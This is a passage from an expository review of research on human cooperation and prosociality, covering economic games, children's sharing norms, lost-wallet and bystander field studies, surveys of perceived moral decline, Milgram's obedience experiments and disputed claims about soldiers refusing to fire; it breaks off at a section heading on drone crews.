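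The links with markets and religion could also have other causes. Communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade. The Au and another New Guinea people, the Sursurunga, gave generously but traded little. The effect of religion disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents, because 89 per cent of the sample followed a world religion and the rest lived in only a few places. Together, the measured factors accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in individual gifts in the dictator game.

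### Punishing gods

Religion could widen cooperation by making people fear a god who sees and punishes wrongdoing that other people miss. Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested this with 591 people in eight communities, including Hadza foragers, Hindus in Mauritius and villagers in Vanuatu. Each player had 30 coins and two cups. For each coin, the player chose a cup in her head and rolled a die with two colours. The colour rolled determined whether the coin should go into the cup she had chosen or the other one.

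Nobody else knew which cup a player had chosen, so she could cheat without being discovered. Honest players would put 15 coins into each cup on average. A player who cheated on one in ten of the rolls that went against her would move 1.5 coins on average, too few to prove that she had cheated, but cheating at that rate would be detectable across a large group. In one game, the cups belonged to the player and to a distant stranger of the same religion. In another, they belonged to a local member and a distant member of the player's religion.

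People who described their god as more punitive and better informed about human thoughts and actions put more coins into the distant stranger's cup in both games. Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the study to 2,228 people in 15 societies and added dictator games. People with these beliefs again favoured local people less and gave more to distant members of their own religion. The effect on how they treated people of other religions varied from place to place.

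These studies compared believers without changing anyone's beliefs, so people who follow rules strictly may simply imagine stricter gods. Belief in supernatural penalties is also found outside world religions. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) report in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* that BaYaka foragers believe failing to share angers the forest and threatens future hunting. Their Bandongo neighbours, who farm and fish, accuse people who have much more than others of witchcraft. Such beliefs support sharing among people who know each other. World religions may have added an obligation to distant strangers, but mainly those of the same faith.

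### Cooperation in 125 countries

The small-scale studies covered few people in each place. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a game with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in nationally representative samples. The researchers paired each participant with a stranger from the same country, and each chose to receive either $100 or $70. If both chose $70, the researchers gave $400 to fight global warming. About 69 per cent of participants chose $70, but people expected only 47 per cent of others to do so, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026).

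That pessimism matters because a donation required both players to cooperate. Suppose a player values each donated dollar at a fraction w of a dollar for herself and believes that her partner will cooperate with probability p. Giving up $30 is worthwhile to her if

p × 400 × w > 30

If she expects a cooperation rate of 47 per cent, w must exceed 0.16, but if she knew the true rate of 69 per cent, it would only have to exceed 0.11. Consistent with this, people cooperated more after learning that most of the world regards climate change as a serious problem. A low rate of cooperation may therefore partly reflect distrust rather than indifference.

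*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project with more than 50,000 people, reported cooperation rates ranging from 28 to 92 per cent across countries. Richer countries and those with better-functioning institutions cooperated more, and countries with a history of tight kinship networks cooperated less. Among migrants living in the same country, those whose ancestors were more distantly related tended to differ more in how much they cooperated, so conditions in the new country had evidently not erased the differences. Genes could in principle explain this, but so could customs passed down in families, because language and custom also diverge as populations separate.

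Spadaro and colleagues (2022), however, detected no significant differences between societies in an analysis of more than 1,500 cooperation studies, which Andre and colleagues discuss. Most of those studies used students, and the rules differed from study to study, so the analysis could have missed differences that appear when everyone plays the same game. But the single game has its own bias, because it also measures how much people care about the climate.

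### Doubts about what the games measure

Players may not believe that their choices are anonymous, or may try to please the experimenter. Henrich's team checked this with versions of the games in which the experimenters could not link choices to players, and concluded that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain the main results. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* found that whether adults refused an unequal split depended partly on what the researchers were dividing.

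A harder problem is that people's choices in the games are only weakly linked to their behavior in daily life. The Hadza gave little to anonymous partners in the games, yet they share food constantly. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that Hadza children shared food with both relatives and non-relatives, usually in both directions, and shared more as they grew older. Among the Tsimane, Gurven and Winking (2008) found little consistent relation between people's choices in several games and how much they shared food, helped with work and contributed to community projects.

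The evidence is better between countries, since Andre and colleagues found that national cooperation rates correlate with rates of blood donation and vaccination. A game may capture how a society expects people to treat strangers but poorly predict which of its members are kind. Low offers from foragers are therefore weak evidence that foragers are less generous. These offers mainly show that forager norms barely cover dealings with anonymous partners and cash.

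### Helping before the age of two

Adults have already learned their society's norms, so psychologists study children to see which behaviour appears earliest. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop a clothes peg and reach for it in vain, or walk into a cupboard door with his hands full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and without being asked. They seldom picked up a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose. In a later experiment, toddlers who had received a toy for helping then helped less than those who had received nothing, so they had not been helping for a reward.

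*The emergence of human prosociality* reports that infants point to show an adult where a lost object is at 12 months, and hand over objects that others cannot reach by 14 months. Callaghan and colleagues (2011) found similar helping at about the same age in Canada and in villages in India and Peru. Vaish and Chai (2026) argue from such work that adults do not impose morality on selfish children.

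Adults do encourage early helping, however. Lew-Levy and colleagues note that San parents in the Kalahari prompt eight-month-old babies to hand things to others and praise them when they do. Encouragement works best on a child who already enjoys handing things over, so early helping is good evidence of a shared disposition, but not evidence that the disposition develops without adults.

Young children's generosity is also limited. Sharing food requires a child to give some up, whereas picking up a peg takes only a few seconds. Two-year-olds generally share only when someone makes clear that they want something. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a study in which children aged three and five from seven cultural groups divided six or seven pieces of food between themselves and an adult. In four of the groups, the most common choice was to keep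 everything. When the items were more valuable, children of both ages were overwhelmingly selfish in all but one group.

### Whether infants prefer helpers

A more ambitious claim is that babies judge others' conduct before they can help anyone. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper in only about one in 4,000 such experiments.

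*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* did not replicate the result in a much larger sample. It tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. About 49 per cent of those 567 chose the helper, as expected by chance. The study is strong evidence that this particular scene does not reveal a reliable preference at that age.

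It does not settle the matter for every scene or measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a story about a ball and recorded where slightly older infants looked instead of what they reached for. They looked longer at the helper, but had difficulty with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Moral judgement in the first year remains unproved, and toddlers' behaviour is much stronger evidence of a disposition to help.

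### Fairness in seven societies

By about age four, children will throw away their own sweets to stop another child from getting more than they do. They start refusing to get more than another child only at about eight, according to McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. Blake and colleagues (2015) tested for the same sequence in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States.

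One child in each pair controlled two handles. One handle gave the children the offered split of sweets, and the other tipped all the sweets into a bowl that neither child could have. When the offer was one sweet for the child at the handles and four for the other, children in all seven societies came to refuse it, though at different ages. When the amounts were reversed, only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda clearly tended to refuse.

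A dislike of getting less than others therefore seems to develop widely, but it protects only the child who has it and may come more from rivalry than from fairness. Giving up an advantage to avoid unfairness to someone else is more clearly prosocial, but it was common only in some societies. Uganda was one of them, which suggests that the behavior is not purely Western.

### Growing towards local norms

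*Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), an earlier study by House and colleagues of 326 children and 120 adults in six societies, found the same contrast between giving that requires a sacrifice and giving that does not. As children grew older, they became more likely to benefit someone else when they lost nothing by doing so, with little difference between societies. When giving required a sacrifice, it became less common in every society as children approached middle childhood. Societies then diverged, as children in each moved towards the behaviour of local adults.

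In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight populations, including Berlin, Pune in India, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza. Each participant chose whether to keep two rewards or keep one and give the other to an absent stranger. About 54 per cent of American adults shared, but only 20 per cent of Shuar and Hadza adults did. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was right, and also if others in their society thought so, regardless of their own opinion. Children's choices began to follow those of local adults at about age eight, and clearly did so after ten.

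In six of the populations, children first watched a video of a local adult who said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, said the reverse, or said that either was fine. Children shared more after the generous message and less after the selfish one, and this effect developed in much the same way in all six populations. If 40 per cent of a group would share after the neutral video, the estimated effects imply that about 74 per cent would share after the generous one and 20 per cent after the selfish one.

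Children may absorb norms less readily than the video results suggest, because a child who hears an adult call one option "good" may only be obeying. House and colleagues suspect that this was true of the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix, who followed the videos at four but did not yet behave like local adults. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, the children who adopted norms received no such instructions. After a brief exposure to how others behaved in a new setting, they inferred what was usual there, extended it to behaviour they had not seen, and followed it only in that setting.

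Recent studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of behaviour. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, measured fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and among the Shuar. In middle childhood, the children's behaviour and judgements tended to converge on their own community's norms. Some children took as much as they could, some cooperated with everyone, and some cooperated depending on the partner. The proportion of each type changed with age and differed between societies.

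Punishing unfairness on a stranger's behalf also begins in childhood. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) reports it in every society tested. *A universal human psychological response* (ASU News, 2020) describes a separate study of six societies, in which such punishment developed similarly among children aged 4 to 14 and responded to social norms.

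### Norms for sharing with outsiders

The BaYaka and the Bandongo live in the same Congolese villages and depend on each other for meat, labour and crops, so their children have to learn how to treat another people as well as their own. Lew-Levy and colleagues had children aged 5 to 17 and adults choose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person, who belonged either to their own group or to the other one. The researchers described each group's development with a curve:

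chance of sharing at age x = s + (d − s) / (1 + e^(−b(x − a)))

Here s is the chance in infancy, d is the chance among local adults, a is the age at which a child is halfway from s to d, and b is the speed of the change. A child has completed 95 per cent of the change by about age a + 3/b, which is 10 if, for example, a is 7 and b is 1.

The researchers expected children to learn to share within their own group first, because they seldom trade with the other group before adolescence. But the children adopted adult habits towards both groups in middle childhood. The study would probably have missed differences of less than a year, and the curve assumes that infants in both groups start from the same point, so it cannot test that assumption. Even so, the result suggests that parochialism is not a fixed stage that children must overcome before they can learn to cooperate with outsiders, and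 that they learn to do so as they grow up where adults cooperate with another group every day.

### A disposition to help and a disposition to learn norms

The evidence supports both a general disposition to help and a disposition to learn local norms, but for different behaviour. Toddlers in very different societies help when it requires little of them, and generosity that takes nothing from the giver increases with age in much the same way across societies. A general disposition to help explains these patterns well. It does not explain why most adults share in one society and few do in another, or why those differences appear mainly between the ages of about eight and ten. The disposition to learn local norms matters more when sharing with strangers means giving something up.

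As Heyes argued, general learning processes could produce the similar timing across societies, since adults everywhere correct children and reward those who fit in. The timing therefore does not prove that humans evolved a special mechanism for norms. Amir says in Duke University's account of the 2026 study, "There's no culture-free development." Under either explanation, children share a capacity to adopt whatever rules surround them, so behaviour can change within a generation without genetic change.

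Comparisons of adults support the same division. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* found that more cooperative societies had stricter norms against failing to cooperate but did not value unselfishness more highly.

A capacity to learn norms can also work against cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues (2008) had students in different countries play public goods games in which they could punish one another. Some players punished those who had contributed the most, which discouraged the generous players from contributing. This punishment was most common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

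## Field studies and repeated surveys of how people treat others

Choices in economic games poorly predict how people treat their neighbours, so field researchers record what people do in kitchens, streets and offices. These people often do not know they are in an experiment. Surveys that repeat the same questions for decades can also track change.

### Small requests among people who know one another

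*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) is a study of everyday life filmed among speakers of eight languages, including Italian, Lao, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The researchers looked for moments when one adult signalled a need for immediate help, for example by asking for a knife or struggling to reach a light switch. In about 41 hours of film they found 1,100 such moments, or one every 2.3 minutes. Of the 950 that ended in a clear response, people complied in 752 (79 per cent), refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108.

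About three-quarters of those who refused gave a reason, such as being busy, and only 7 per cent just said no. People who helped almost never explained why, presumably because everyone expected them to help. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than others, which may be their way of coping with persistent demands, but they rarely refused outright. How often people made requests depended more on what they were doing than on their culture. People asked for something every 1.7 minutes while cooking or repairing things, and every 7.7 minutes while only talking.

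Friends and neighbours were as likely to get help as relatives were. This is compatible with Hamilton's rule, because passing a knife takes so little effort that even a small chance of a returned favour makes it worthwhile. Relatedness should matter more when helping requires a real sacrifice, as it did for the students who held a painful position to earn money for their relatives.

Everyday help thus varied much less between cultures than gifts to strangers do in the dictator game, and a shared disposition is a reasonable explanation. But the 79 per cent figure probably overstates willingness to help, because people tend not to ask for things they expect others to refuse. The people in the films also knew one another and would meet again, much like members of a forager camp.

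### Whether cities suppress helping

The psychologist Stanley Milgram argued in 1970 that cities make people less helpful by overloading them. A city dweller passes more people in a day than she can attend to, so she spends less time on each and ignores anyone who seems to be none of her business. Eventually, not getting involved becomes a norm. If Milgram was right, city dwellers may be as capable of sympathy as anyone else but often fail to notice the distress that would arouse it.

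Robert Levine, another psychologist, compared how often people helped strangers in different cities by having researchers drop a pen, struggle to pick up magazines while wearing a leg brace, or pose as a blind person waiting to cross a road. Across 36 American cities, people helped less in the more densely populated ones. In a later study of 23 cities around the world, the rate of helping ranged from 93 per cent in Rio de Janeiro to 40 per cent in Kuala Lumpur. Rio is much larger than Kuala Lumpur, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

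Levine's teams worked in city centres and used one measure of wealth for each city, so they could not detect differences between neighbourhoods within a city. Zwirner and Raihani (2020), in *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers*, chose rich and poor neighbourhoods in 12 British cities and 12 towns and villages. They left 879 stamped letters on pavements and windscreens, dropped cards in front of 398 pedestrians, and stepped into the road in front of 90 cars. People posted 55 per cent of the letters, 33 per cent of pedestrians helped pick up the cards, and 31 per cent of drivers stopped.

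There was no detectable difference in helping between cities and towns. For the letters and cards together, people helped in 50 per cent of trials in cities and 44 per cent in towns. However, the odds of getting help were about 2.3 times as high in richer neighbourhoods as in poorer ones. Given the overall helping rate of 47 per cent, this is roughly the difference between 37 per cent in poor neighbourhoods and 58 per cent in rich ones. The city neighbourhoods in the study were poorer on average than the towns, and a similar imbalance could have made cities look unfriendly in earlier research.

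However, this is a weak test of Milgram's theory. Zwirner and Raihani left out London, and their city neighbourhoods had about 4,000 people per square kilometre, less than twice the density of their towns. Manhattan's density is more than 25,000. Earlier studies also conflict. Zwirner and Raihani cite a review of 46 comparisons, in which city dwellers helped strangers more in nine and there was no difference in ten. Overload may reduce helping in the most crowded places, but ordinary city life does not seem to.

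The reason people help less in poor neighbourhoods is unclear. People with little money may be less able to do favours that may not be returned, or may trust strangers less. The neighbourhood itself could also matter, since a letter on a littered pavement looks more like rubbish. The result fits Buchanan and Powell's argument that security widens moral concern, but it does not show that poor people are less kind to those they know.

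Wealth also has different effects within and between countries. In Levine's international study, people helped more in countries with lower economic output. By contrast, *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* (2025) found that richer people in 76 countries reported more donating, volunteering and helping of strangers. This behaviour was self-reported, and richer people can more easily afford to donate.

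In the card experiment, 47 per cent of pedestrians helped when Zwirner asked them to, compared with 21 per cent when she said nothing. Twenty per cent of pedestrians with a companion helped, compared with 43 per cent of those who were alone. Zwirner and Raihani had expected people with a companion to help more, because the companion would think well of them. Those with a companion may have been busy talking, or unwilling to keep a friend waiting.

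### Bystanders at street fights

Psychologists have studied how the presence of others affects helping since the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched for half an hour without helping her, but later researchers disputed this. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the idea with students who heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four. Psychologists call this decline the bystander effect and attribute it mainly to each person feeling less responsible when others could act.

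The victim's chance of getting help is a separate matter. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five listeners each help with a probability of 0.31, independently of one another, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. For two listeners at 0.62, it is 86 per cent. Both are practically the same as the 85 per cent for a single listener. Darley and Latané's figures therefore imply that the victim was about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one, even though each of the five was far less likely to act.

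Researchers cannot ethically stage violent attacks, so Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster (*Would I be Helped?*, 2019). The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to serious assaults. In 91 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help a victim, for example by stepping between the opponents, pulling one away or comforting someone. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 per cent. The researchers detected no difference between the cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

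The footage does not refute the bystander effect, because nobody knows what the same people would have done alone. But according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025), a meta-analysis had already found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make people more likely to step in. A fight is harder to misread than a noise on an intercom, and several people can restrain an attacker more safely than one can. Camera studies summarised in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) found that bystanders who intervened were rarely attacked, and that larger, coordinated groups were better at calming fights.

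The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence of kindness to strangers because Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends of the opponents. Later camera research found that social ties to those involved help predict who steps in, so someone attacked while alone might get less help than the figure suggests. The cameras also covered only central business and nightlife districts, not Cape Town's more violent outlying townships.

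### Lost wallets

A person who returns a lost wallet helps a stranger she will probably never meet. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), researchers handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, hotels, museums, post offices, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. They said they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a shopping list, a key and business cards giving the supposed owner's name and email address. Some held no money, and others held local currency worth $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

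Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, three countries | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
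|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Cohn and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people report a wallet if

concern for the owner + reluctance to feel like a thief > money gained by keeping it + effort of reporting it

Adding money to a wallet raises the gain from keeping it, but it can strengthen the motives for returning it by more. To test whether concern for the owner was one of those motives, the researchers left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable only to its owner. The reporting rate fell by 9 percentage points. To test whether people were also reluctant to feel like thieves, they asked people in the same three countries how much keeping each wallet would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money, but the key made no reliable difference.

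Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the results, as security cameras, onlookers and state laws on lost property had little effect on the difference money made. Employees who returned wallets generally left the cash inside, since the researchers recovered more than 98 per cent of the money in the wallets they collected. The effect of money appeared in countries with very different institutions, so a widely shared concern for others and for one's own self-image could explain it. But both concerns depend partly on local rules about property, which children learn early. Employees who are handed a wallet at work may also feel a professional duty that a passer-by would not.

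National reporting rates for lost wallets ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* lists Switzerland and Norway at the top and China and Morocco at the bottom. Differences in national income did not explain most of this variation. Rates tended to be higher in countries with more inclusive political institutions and moral norms that extend beyond people's own group.

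### What an unanswered email measures

The low Chinese figure started a dispute, because few people in China use email in daily life. An employee who kept a wallet safe for its owner to collect would have counted as not reporting it. In *Unraveling Controversies Over Civic Honesty Measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also tried to recover the wallets. They received roughly as few emails as before but recovered about 78 per cent of the wallets. They proposed that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, tend to keep a lost wallet safe instead of contacting its owner.

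Three of the original researchers accepted the recovery figures but rejected the explanation. Yang and colleagues had put a measure of collectivism and a separate marker for each city in the same statistical model. Because the measure had only one value per city, the model could not separate the effect of collectivism from other differences between cities, and its estimate for collectivism changed from positive to negative depending on which city served as the baseline. *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* (Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn) reports that none of 4,400 corrected versions of the model showed a significant link between collectivism and recovery. It also reports that 88 per cent of wallets came back complete when the employee had emailed, compared with 64 per cent when the employee had not, so emails carry some information about honesty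 even in China.

In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) let employees contact a wallet's owner by scanning a code for WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app. Employees reported 59 per cent of wallets without money, compared with 7 per cent in the original experiment. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because they worked in only two cities and some of their wallets came with messages encouraging people to report them. Even so, a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat the national ranking as a ranking of honesty. The effect of money is a more reliable finding, because employees within each country could contact the owner in the same way whether or not the wallet contained cash.

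People tend to underestimate the chance of getting a lost wallet back. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2025* compared survey answers with the results of the 40-country experiment and found that the actual return rate was about twice what people expected. The Nordic countries ranked among the highest for both expected and actual returns. The gap may be partly because the experimenters gave the wallets to employees at a counter, while survey respondents probably pictured a stranger finding theirs in the street. Pessimism also depends on how researchers ask, since the American public in Cohn's study overestimated how often empty wallets would be reported and underestimated how often full ones would be.

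### Cooperation and empathy over the decades

None of these field experiments has run long enough to show a trend. The longest record of behaviour comes from laboratory games. Yuan and colleagues (2022) pooled 511 American studies of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games between strangers, with more than 63,000 players, and found that cooperation rose slightly between 1956 and 2017. Cooperation also tended to be higher after periods when more Americans lived in cities or alone, contrary to the theory that city life makes people colder. Most players were students, though, and students in 2017 came from a broader range of families than those in 1956.

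Sara Konrath and colleagues (2011) combined 72 samples of American students who had rated their own concern for others and their tendency to see things from another person's point of view. Both scores fell between 1979 and 2009, and concern fell most steeply after 2000. Konrath's team later added data up to 2018 and found that the scores had been rising since about 2008 and were close to their late-1970s levels. The fall and recovery may not reflect a change in how students treated others, because the standard they judged themselves by could have shifted.

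More recent figures come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in most countries whether they have donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. The World Happiness Report (2025) says that these acts increased in every region during the COVID-19 pandemic. They declined between 2023 and 2024 but were still about 10 per cent more common than before the pandemic. Helping strangers was up by 18 per cent, according to Human Progress' *Acts of kindness 10 percent higher than before 2020*. More people needed help during the pandemic, which may explain the initial rise better than greater kindness does, but that explanation is weaker for 2024.

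### The belief that people are getting worse

Most people believe that morality is declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 poll questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84 per cent of them, most respondents said that morality had declined, and the share who said so did not change over the seventy years. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

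To find out whether people had in fact become worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 survey questions that American pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart between 1965 and 2020. The questions were about the present, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

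That figure is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose 55 per cent of people in an early survey said that others were usually helpful, and 50 per cent of an equally large sample said so later. The year would explain only about 0.25 per cent of the variation in individual answers, even though the equivalent of one person in twenty had switched from yes to no. The surveys are good evidence against a steep decline in everyday kindness, but they could have missed a modest decline or improvement.

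However, many respondents described a steep decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how kind, honest, nice and good people were in different years. The average rating was 5.1 for the year of the respondent's birth and 4.3 for 2021. Ratings for 20 and 40 years before the respondent's birth were about the same as for the birth year, so people of all ages placed the start of the decline at roughly the time they were born. They also thought that the people they knew personally had improved.

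Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce this belief. People hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, which makes the present look bad. Memories of bad events also fade or lose their emotional force faster than memories of good ones, so the past looks better than it was. This would explain why people do not apply the belief to their friends, whom they mostly see behaving well, or to the years before their birth, which they cannot remember. They acknowledge that their studies do not establish that these biases are the cause.

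In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. If everyday behaviour stayed roughly the same, much of this decline in trust was unwarranted. Pessimism about others can itself reduce cooperation, as results from the game in 125 countries suggested.

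## Studies of physical distance, large numbers and online anonymity

For most of human history, people who hurt someone could usually see the victim's face and hear their cries, and often knew their name. If empathy and restraint evolved to respond to such cues, both should weaken when technology removes those cues. A bomber crew cannot see the people below, and a newspaper may report a famine as a number. Researchers have tested the effect of losing each cue, with very uneven results.

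### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, in which 44 per cent of 740 volunteers continued to 450 volts. Four of the versions varied the distance between teacher and learner.

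| Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Another room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Hearing a stranger's cries through a wall had almost no effect on how many people went to 450 volts, but fewer did so when he was in the room. The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, though the overall decline probably isn't. A familiar voice had a much larger effect than a stranger's. When the learner in the other room was the teacher's friend or relative, only 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts.

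Distance made an order to hurt someone easier to obey, but it did not make the volunteers want to hurt anyone. When they could choose the voltage themselves, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was in another room as usual. Having someone else give the shocks also made it easier to obey. When the volunteer only read out the questions and another person pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

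Milgram ran his versions one after another, so the volunteers or the staging could have differed in other ways. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* describes a 2024 experiment in which Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by randomly assigning 160 people to different seating arrangements. For ethical reasons, they stopped at 150 volts. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 people (71 per cent) obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 (88 per cent) when he was elsewhere. Moving the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience from 86 to 74 per cent.

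Doliński and Grzyb think the volunteers were torn because they did not want to harm either the learner or the experimenter. The experimenter had paid them and hoped for good data, so refusing meant letting him down. If this is right, a sense of obligation that normally supports cooperation worked against the learner, and it was strongest when the experimenter was nearby.

The main challenge to Milgram is that many volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports an unpublished analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief had made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 190 times. But the volunteers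 described their beliefs afterwards, and someone who had just gone to 450 volts had a reason to say he had doubted the shocks.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reply in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that most volunteers said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications around the world, some only loosely based on the original. Doubt about the shocks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the obedience, but it could explain some of the effect of distance, because a learner behind a wall may have been easier to doubt than one whose hand the teacher was holding.

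Obedience looks less orderly in recordings of Milgram's sessions. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 sessions. None of the volunteers who went to 450 volts followed the memory test's procedure throughout, and they broke it in 48 per cent of the shock sequences. Most often they read the next question while the learner was still screaming, which guaranteed another wrong answer. Volunteers who eventually quit had broken the procedure in 31 per cent of sequences. Part of this gap may be due to timing, since violations became more common as the protests grew, and those who quit missed the later stages.

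Talking over the screams may have been a way to shut them out, which would help explain why the screams had so little effect on obedience. But the tapes cannot show why the volunteers, who may just have been anxious to finish, did this.

### Whether soldiers refuse to fire

The best-known evidence for a natural reluctance to kill comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that no more than 15 to 20 per cent of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle, and that an inner resistance to killing held back the rest. He said he had learned this from group interviews with soldiers soon after combat.

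Marshall probably did not have the data to support his ratio of fire. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, notes that Marshall claimed to have interviewed more than 600 companies. By Marshall's own estimate of how long each interview took, the interviews would have continued until well after the war. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, spoke to an officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall took only brief notes, and firing came up incidentally. Chambers concludes that the famous figure was probably a guess.

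Other wartime records suggest the opposite. Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021) summarises Engen's study of 161 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed within weeks of leaving combat. No officer complained of too little fire. Those who commented on the amount usually complained of too much, because nervous soldiers wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. Marshall watched American troops on Makin Island in 1943 shoot at anything that moved, but he chose not to report it at the time.

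Even if Marshall's figures had been accurate, they would not have shown that soldiers resisted killing. Soldiers may hold their fire because they are afraid, have no visible target or are under orders to wait. Marshall's interviews covered one action per company, so he could not know whether the same men failed to fire every time. If each man had an independent 20 per cent chance of firing in any action, about 89 per cent would have fired at least once after ten actions.

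Engen (2012) goes further in *Killing for their Country*, arguing that military history, psychology and evolutionary biology offer little support for an innate resistance to killing. The Canadian records do not quite establish this, because a soldier can fire often but deliberately aim at no one, and an officer counting shots would not notice. However, the records do remove the main historical evidence for the aversion to violence that Thomson and Halstead attribute to foragers.

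### Drone crews

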